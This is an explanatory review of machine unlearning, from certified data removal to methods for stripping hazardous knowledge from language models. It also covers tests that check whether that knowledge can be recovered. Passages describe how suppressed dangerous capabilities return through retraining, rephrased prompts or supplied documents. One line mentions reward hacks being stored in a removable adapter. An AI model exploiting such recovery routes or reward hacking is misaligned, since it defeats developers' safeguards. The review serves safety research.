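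In logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, the curvature of the loss changes with the weights, so one step lands slightly off the new minimum. Someone could use the remaining error to learn about the deleted example. Guo and colleagues proved an upper limit on this error that shrinks as the dataset grows, and they hide the error by adding a random term to the loss when they first train the model. Errors from successive deletions add up, and once the total is too large for the random term to hide, the model must be retrained.

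Removing one example from linear classifiers trained on a million photographs took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining them. The classifiers used features from a network that did not itself need any data removed. They could support more than 10,000 deletions, but the added randomness and stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) lowered their accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. In a model trained on handwritten digits, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest corrections because they had influenced the model most.

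The guarantee depends on convexity. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, and with regularisation it has exactly one minimum. Retraining must end there wherever it starts, so the slope and curvature at w*, with a limit on how fast the curvature changes, are enough to bound the error. The loss of a deep network has many minima. Retraining from scratch may end in a different one, and the slope and curvature at the current weights give no information about it. Training also usually stops before the gradients cancel, and where the loss curves downwards, a Newton step can increase it. Size is another obstacle, since the Hessian of a network with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries.

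### Guarantees for neural networks

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use noise to avoid needing a convex loss. One version of their method first scales down the weights if they exceed a set size. A model that saw the deleted data and one that did not are then at most a known distance apart, whatever the shape of the loss. The method then trains further on the retained data, limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise to each step. The noise gradually makes it hard to tell whether the model saw the deleted data.

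In one run on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, 30 such steps reduced the network's accuracy almost to zero. Within about one pass of ordinary training on the retained data, it became more accurate than a network retrained from scratch. The noisy network had evidently kept useful information that its accuracy did not reflect.

The savings were modest. A network with only 20,000 weights reached 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 23 passes through the data instead of 30. In a larger test, the researchers changed only the last few layers of a network trained on public images, and it reached 60% accuracy on a harder dataset after 32 passes instead of 34. They acknowledge that the method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows.

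Other recent work mostly improves the guarantees for convex models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that a second Newton step makes the approximation much more accurate when a model has many features. If the number of features grows a hundredfold, the error falls tenfold after one step and a thousandfold after two. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) extends Newton-type methods to deletions that move the best weights far, although its worked example is still a linear model. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) proves a lower limit on the lost accuracy that nearly matches what its own algorithm achieves, so some loss of accuracy seems unavoidable. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) suggests that such proofs might extend to a deep network if a deletion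 is small enough to keep the network in the same valley of the loss surface.

### What a finished model no longer contains

A company that no longer has its training data, or does not want to reopen it for every request, has to remove examples using only the finished model and the forget set (the examples to remove). Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that this is sometimes impossible. For example, a learner that stores only the smallest positive example it has seen will store 3 after training on either {3, 5, 9} or {3, 8, 9}. After forgetting 3, it should store 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the stored 3 and the forget set are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which answer is right.

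Radić and colleagues show that, for learners of this kind, preparing for up to m deletions can require storing roughly m times as much information about the training data as ordinary learning does. Preparing for deletions may therefore work against the aim of protecting privacy.

The order of training also affects unlearning. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets, changing only the position of the one they would later remove, the forget set. Retraining without the forget set would use the same three datasets in the same order for every version, so unlearning should have brought every version to the same model. Instead, the versions behaved differently within a few steps of unlearning with methods that used only the forget set. Unlearning was usually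 slowest when the forget set had come last. The result does not cover methods that also use the retained data.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, measured how far such methods fall short. Their auditor repeatedly trains a model on data that includes a random half of a set of batches, has the algorithm remove those batches, and then guesses from the resulting model which batches were used. The more often the guesses are right, the higher ε must be. For certified methods, including one by Koloskova's team, the audit gave very low values, which is consistent with the guarantees but doesn't prove them. For methods without a guarantee, it often gave values above 50 or 60. An ε of 50 allows a test result to be 5 × 10²¹ times as likely for one kind of model as for the other, so it offers no real protection. One method that failed was further training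 on only the retained data.

Even when a model treats forgotten examples as it should, its behaviour on similar inputs may reveal that it was trained on them. Hsu and colleagues made unnoticeably small changes to forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures. For more than 7% of the pictures, a model that had undergone unlearning still recognised altered versions that a retrained model got wrong. They prove that certified models can also differ in this way. But with ε at 1 and δ at 0.00001, the values that Koloskova and colleagues used, the probability in Hsu and colleagues' theorem is only about 3 in 100,000, so the measured rate is a better reason for concern than the theorem.

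### Undoing examples and removing what they exemplify

All these definitions compare a model with one that was never trained on the forget set, but the second model may still have learned the same content from other data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes separate names for two goals. Untraining undoes the effect of training on particular examples, so its target is a model trained on everything else. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, removes the concept or behaviour that the examples represent, so its target is a model trained without any examples of it, whether or not they are in the forget set.

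They illustrate this with a model that recognises shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises circles because it was trained on many others, but it gets the star wrong because it was trained on few stars. After unlearning, it fails on all circles and stars.

Untraining changes a model most when the model has memorised the examples being removed. Researchers measure memorisation as the probability that a model predicts an example's label when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because a model is unlikely to give that label unless it was trained on that picture. If every example in the forget set scores near zero and has little influence on the model's predictions for other examples, perfect untraining leaves the model almost unchanged.

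A fact in the forget set may also follow from the retained data. Suppose a woman asks a company to delete a message in which she gives her birth year as 1980, but another document, which stays in the data, mentions that she turned 40 in 2020. If models trained on everything give her birth year correctly 98% of the time, and models trained without the message work it out 90% of the time, the memorisation score is 0.08. A model that has perfectly unlearned the message should still give the right year 90% of the time.

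If the company instead trains its model never to give the year, the model fails the standard. A retrained model gives the year with probability 0.9 and the company's model gives it with probability 0, so no value of ε can meet the standard while δ is small. The model's unusual failure to give the year could also reveal that someone had asked for a deletion.

The woman may reasonably be unsatisfied with a model that still gives her birth year nine times in ten. Removing the fact would mean finding every document that supports it, and it is unclear which documents those are. The document about her birthday is one, but a dated school photograph might also be enough to reveal the year. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that, in practice, nobody may be able to list all the relevant examples. They add that some general abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, may have no natural set of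 examples to remove.

Confusing the two goals also leads to the wrong tests. An attack designed to detect whether particular examples were in the training data is a good test of untraining, but a model could pass it and still have a dangerous skill learned from other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods worked when researchers had identified all the bad examples but failed badly when they had identified only some.

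### Why extinction does not meet this standard

A rat that has undergone extinction has heard the tone with shocks and then without them, but untraining would have to leave it like a rat that had never had the shocks. Savings, renewal and reinstatement would each show that extinction had not met this standard, and so would overcorrection. The mice that took longer to relearn a tone than they had taken to learn it would not meet it, nor would the language model that resisted wrong hints better after correction than it had before its bad training. A trainer might prefer the corrected model to the original, but its behavior still reflects its training history.

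The Rescorla-Wagner rule can be used to compare extinction with the removal of training data. After 100 pairings of a tone with food at a learning rate of 0.2, the tone's associative strength is practically 1. One trial without food lowers it to 0.8. Removing one of the 100 pairings from the animal's history leaves it practically at 1, because the other 99 produce almost the same strength. An experimenter would have to remove every pairing to bring the strength to zero by deletion.

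## Removing a capability and testing whether it is gone

A developer who wants a language model to be useless for making biological weapons has no list of the texts to remove, because the ability may come from thousands of ordinary scientific papers. Methods for removing a capability therefore use two samples of text. The forget set represents the capability, and the retain set represents what the model should still be able to do.

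*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used test of unlearning methods for dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry to cover knowledge that is close to what an attacker would need but safe to publish. Developers train the model to forget scientific papers and code, without access to the questions, so a lower score means that the forgetting has spread beyond the text they used. A low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts. Researchers usually also report the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, to see what else it has lost.

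### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example, so an obvious way to undo it is to raise the loss on the forget set. Gradient ascent does this by minimising

L = average over the forget set of log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation of the text. This makes the model less likely to produce the text, but log p has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further.

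When a model learns a new answer to an old question, training pushes against the old answer less as that answer becomes less likely. In gradient ascent, the push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the old answer, so it is strongest once the answer has gone. The weights, which other knowledge also depends on, therefore keep changing for as long as training continues.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a dataset of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. They trained a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on the whole dataset, then tried to remove some of the authors. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the data, the model came closest to one retrained without those authors after six updates, then rapidly got worse, which they call catastrophic collapse. Models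 that had undergone gradient ascent often produced repeated words or gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the right time to stop varied between cases with no clear pattern.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected ones, which here are the forget set. Its loss is

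L = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the text and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p equals p₀, so the weight is 1 and NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. With β at 1, the weight falls to 0.02 when p reaches a hundredth of p₀. As β goes to zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

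For a small comparison, suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is the answer's score. p starts at 90%, the learning rate is 0.2 and β is 1.

| Updates | Gradient ascent: probability | Gradient ascent: score | NPO: probability | NPO: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.2 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 54% | 0.2 | 59% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.02% | −8.6 | 8% | −2.4 |
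| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁰% | −188.6 | 0.25% | −6.0 |

Both methods remove the answer, but gradient ascent keeps lowering the score by 0.2 with every update. Suppose the model also answers an unrelated question correctly 90% of the time, and the two questions share enough features that the second score changes by 5% as much as the first. After 1,000 updates, gradient ascent has lowered the second score by 9.5, and the model answers that question correctly less than 0.1% of the time. NPO has lowered the second score by 0.4, and the model still answers correctly 86% of the time.

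Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance the weights move from their starting point grows linearly with the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. When they tried removing 10% of TOFU, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set passed their test of forgetting while keeping most of the model's other abilities. To pass, a model's answers had to show no statistically significant difference from those of a retrained model, which is weaker than showing that the two are the same. After this combined training, the model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors.

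### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO both act on the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the hidden states that pass from one layer to the next. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

L = average over the forget set of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖h − h₀‖²

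Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's state for the same text, and u is a fixed random direction. c sets how far to push the state in that direction, and α sets how strongly to protect other knowledge. The chosen layer produces nearly the same meaningless state for any text like the forget set, while its state for other text stays close to the original model's.

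In Dang and colleagues' comparison, RMU lowered the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 63.7% to 28.8% on the WMDP biology questions, and from 43.5% to 28.8% on the cybersecurity questions. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%. Choosing at random among four answers scores 25% on average. If the model chooses at random whenever it can't answer a question, its biology scores mean it could answer 52% of the questions before RMU and 5% after.

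Dang and colleagues showed that the scrambled states make the model less confident in every word it produces, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU worked poorly in the middle and later layers, where hidden states were already longer than the target c·u and training failed to move them. Scaling the target to the length of each state fixed this. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing hidden states without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge.

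NPO and RMU are still common baselines. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method with lower WMDP scores and higher MMLU scores than either. But these scores measure only how a model answers questions.

### What the tests can miss

The simplest test is to measure accuracy on the questions the model was meant to forget, but this is also the easiest test to pass without removing anything. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites an earlier attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, after which other researchers recovered some of the information just by changing the question format.

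A stricter test compares the model's answers with those of a model that never saw the material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that even a perfect match would not prove the capability was gone. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until the outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third network, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The two imitators behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights. The researchers got the same result with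 multiplication and division in place of Korean.

Tests of a model's internal layers can find information that never reaches the output, but they can also miss it. Deeb and Roger note that simple probes find little of the forgotten knowledge in the hidden states of RMU models, although carefully written prompts can still extract it. If the model scrambles those states, the knowledge can remain in the weights, where these probes don't detect it.

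Relearning tests change the weights, so they can expose knowledge that the other tests miss. But their results are easy to misread, because any working network can learn, whether or not it retained the knowledge.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked inside image classifiers after applying 12 unlearning methods. They took a transformer pretrained on a very large photo collection, fine-tuned it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and used each method to remove the class "bird". To find what the network used to recognise birds, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's activity using only a few features at a time. They picked 20 features active mainly for birds. Switching these off in the original model cut its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and hardly affected other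 classes.

They then showed bird pictures to both the original and the unlearned model, and changed the unlearned model's bird features according to

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If later layers then produced the answer "bird", Jang and colleagues counted the class as suppressed instead of deleted. By this measure, most of the methods had only suppressed it. Even a model retrained from the pretrained network on only the other nine classes failed this test. It never produced the answer "bird" without the change, but with the change it did so for 95.7% to 99.6% of bird pictures, depending on the layer. On a second dataset, with petrol pumps as the forgotten class, the figures were 43% to 99%.

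Jang and colleagues conclude that retraining from a pretrained checkpoint leaves behind general features from pretraining. This is plausible, and it matters to anyone who downloads a pretrained model and later has to remove a class. But the retrained model counts as perfect untraining, because it never used the fine-tuning pictures of birds. It can still recognise birds, an ability that may come from the photos used in pretraining.

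The formula also supplies much of the information it is supposed to recover. If a bird feature has a value of 4 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned one, the new value is 31, far above the original. A successful recovery shows that the later layers still turn bird features into the answer "bird", but the information that the picture contains a bird came from the original model.

A failure to restore the class is also ambiguous. If unlearning left the feature at 4 and changed only later layers, the formula gives 4 again and the answer stays wrong. EU-K, the only method that stayed at 0% throughout, works by resetting layers. If it reset only later ones, the bird features could be intact.

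### Relearning a class without its pictures

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested whether a network could relearn a forgotten class without training on real pictures. They generated random points in the space of the network's final features and recorded how the network classified each one. They kept the labels of the points it classified confidently and gave the forgotten class's label to the points it was least sure of, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. They then retrained only the last layer on these points and tested the network on real pictures.

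They ran the same procedure on a control network trained without the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, this network recognised an average of 33% of the class's pictures afterwards. Features that separate cats from lorries also help separate birds from both. Without the control, a researcher might have mistaken recognition at that level for surviving memory.

The table compares the two studies on CIFAR-10. The restoration figures are for birds, at whichever layer gave the highest result. The relearning figures are averages over all ten classes.

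| Method | "Bird" restored by Jang and colleagues | Class relearned in Dehghani and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 99.6% | 33% |
| SCRUB | 100% | 33% |
| Random Label | 100% | 72% |
| SalUn | 96.3% | 81% |
| Bad Teacher | 0.6% | 96% |

The studies reach nearly opposite results on two of the methods. Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate an incompetent one on the forgotten class, looks like deletion in the restoration test, but the class came back almost completely in the relearning test. SCRUB looks like pure suppression in the restoration test, but its networks did no better than the control in the relearning test. The studies used different types of network, which may explain part of the disagreement. The relearning results deserve more weight because they come with a control and use nothing from the original model.

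Even so, the results vary with the data. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the control relearned 39% of the class's pictures on average. Networks that had undergone a method called DELETE relearned 34%, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10. Dehghani and colleagues also warn that a class that fails to return may not be fully erased, since their procedure retrains only the last layer.

### What a fair relearning test needs

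A fair test needs a control system that never learned the material but is otherwise as similar as possible, with the same design and the same amount of other training. Without that similarity, general knowledge or loss of plasticity could explain the difference between the two systems.

The retraining data must also not teach the answers being tested. Deeb and Roger met this condition by using facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They had a model with 8 billion weights unlearn all the facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it only on the rest. Any improvement on the tested facts must therefore come from information that was already in the model before retraining.

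They checked this with invented people and random birth years. A model that had never learned any of the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out people after retraining on the others, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

For knowledge from the model's original training, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, whether the unlearning method was gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU or training on wrong answers. Guessing accounts for some of this. If the original model scored 70%, a model that remembered nothing would still appear to have recovered 36%. But 88% is high enough to suggest that little was erased. Much of the knowledge also came back when the researchers had applied RMU so strongly that it badly damaged the model's other abilities.

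Some unlearning methods worked better on facts the model had learned recently. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the invented birth years and then removed them, recovery was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model new facts in order to remove them, make unlearning look more successful than it would be for older knowledge.

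The method cannot test skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent facts, because practising one part teaches the others. A model might also pass the test while still holding the facts if it hid each one in a different way, since recovering some would not help recover the rest. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some birth years while still giving others of the same kind, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. They accept that results might differ in more natural cases.

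### Filtering the training data

The surest way to produce a model without some knowledge is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list. In some versions, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

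Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models that the researchers had treated after training. This resistance is to be expected, since a filtered model has no old knowledge to uncover and must learn the material from scratch.

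Filtering has a small cost only for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, because filtering an existing model's data means training it again. Filters also discard harmless text. In the last phase of training, the keyword list flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier classified nearly half of those as acceptable.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles hidden states much as RMU does, helped prevent this. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

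### Removable weights and fresh networks

Developers could also prepare for removal during training by directing what a model learns from certain material into weights that they can later delete. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed this method, called gradient routing, in 2024. GRAFT, which stored reward hacks in a removable adapter, applied it in 2026. Gradient routing requires labels for at least some of the unwanted material during training.

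For a model that already exists, Lee and colleagues propose unlearning followed by distillation. They first suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed network's outputs. Knowledge that the suppressed network retains but that doesn't affect its outputs cannot transfer to the new one. In their language and arithmetic experiments, the new networks relearned the missing capability far more slowly than the suppressed ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as a network that had never learned it.

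Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one instead of replacing it:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random numbers

The suppressed model is unchanged when α is 0, and nothing of it remains when α and β are both 1. Between these settings, a larger α makes the capability harder to relearn, but repairing the damage takes more training. At the strongest settings, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a judgement on every document.

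The results were less impressive on a real model. When the researchers applied a milder version to Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, dangerous knowledge returned more slowly, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of repair training, which used text equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data. A developer with more computing power could test that explanation.

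### Training for resistance to relearning

Other methods leave the weights in place and try to make them hard to retrain. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights where small changes barely affect the output. Representation noising adds noise to the hidden states that harmful text produces. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, both methods failed as retraining continued. Deeb and Roger searched more widely for effective training settings and found that a model protected by representation noising could then regain as much accuracy as the unprotected original.

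A third method, TAR, trains the model to withstand simulated attempts at retraining. O'Brien and colleagues did not use it because it took a lot of computation and was delicate. They cite earlier tests in which TAR had limited success in resisting retraining and left models less fluent and less capable at other tasks.

Like loss of plasticity, these methods can slow relearning even when the knowledge is intact. Deeb and Roger's test helps because it checks facts that were held out of the retraining. Recovering even a few of them shows that the knowledge survived, however long the retraining took.

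### When suppression is enough

Safety does not always require removing knowledge from the weights. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making information hard enough to reach may suffice. If a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers and does not let customers retrain it, ordinary users cannot make the model relearn what was suppressed. The company can also screen prompts and answers. Suppression is then one of several barriers, and it takes little compute. Dang and colleagues' RMU runs took 500 updates on two graphics processors.

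Suppression can also be enough when the aim is to prevent accidents, such as a model outputting someone's telephone number unasked, because nobody is trying to recover the information. It is less suitable for a person with a legal right to have data deleted, who may care whether the company still holds it in any form.

Suppressing a capability without erasing it is least suitable for models whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model however they like, and its developer cannot recall the copies if a safeguard fails. Erasure also has limits, because a model that never learned a dangerous fact can still help a user apply it if given a document that contains it.
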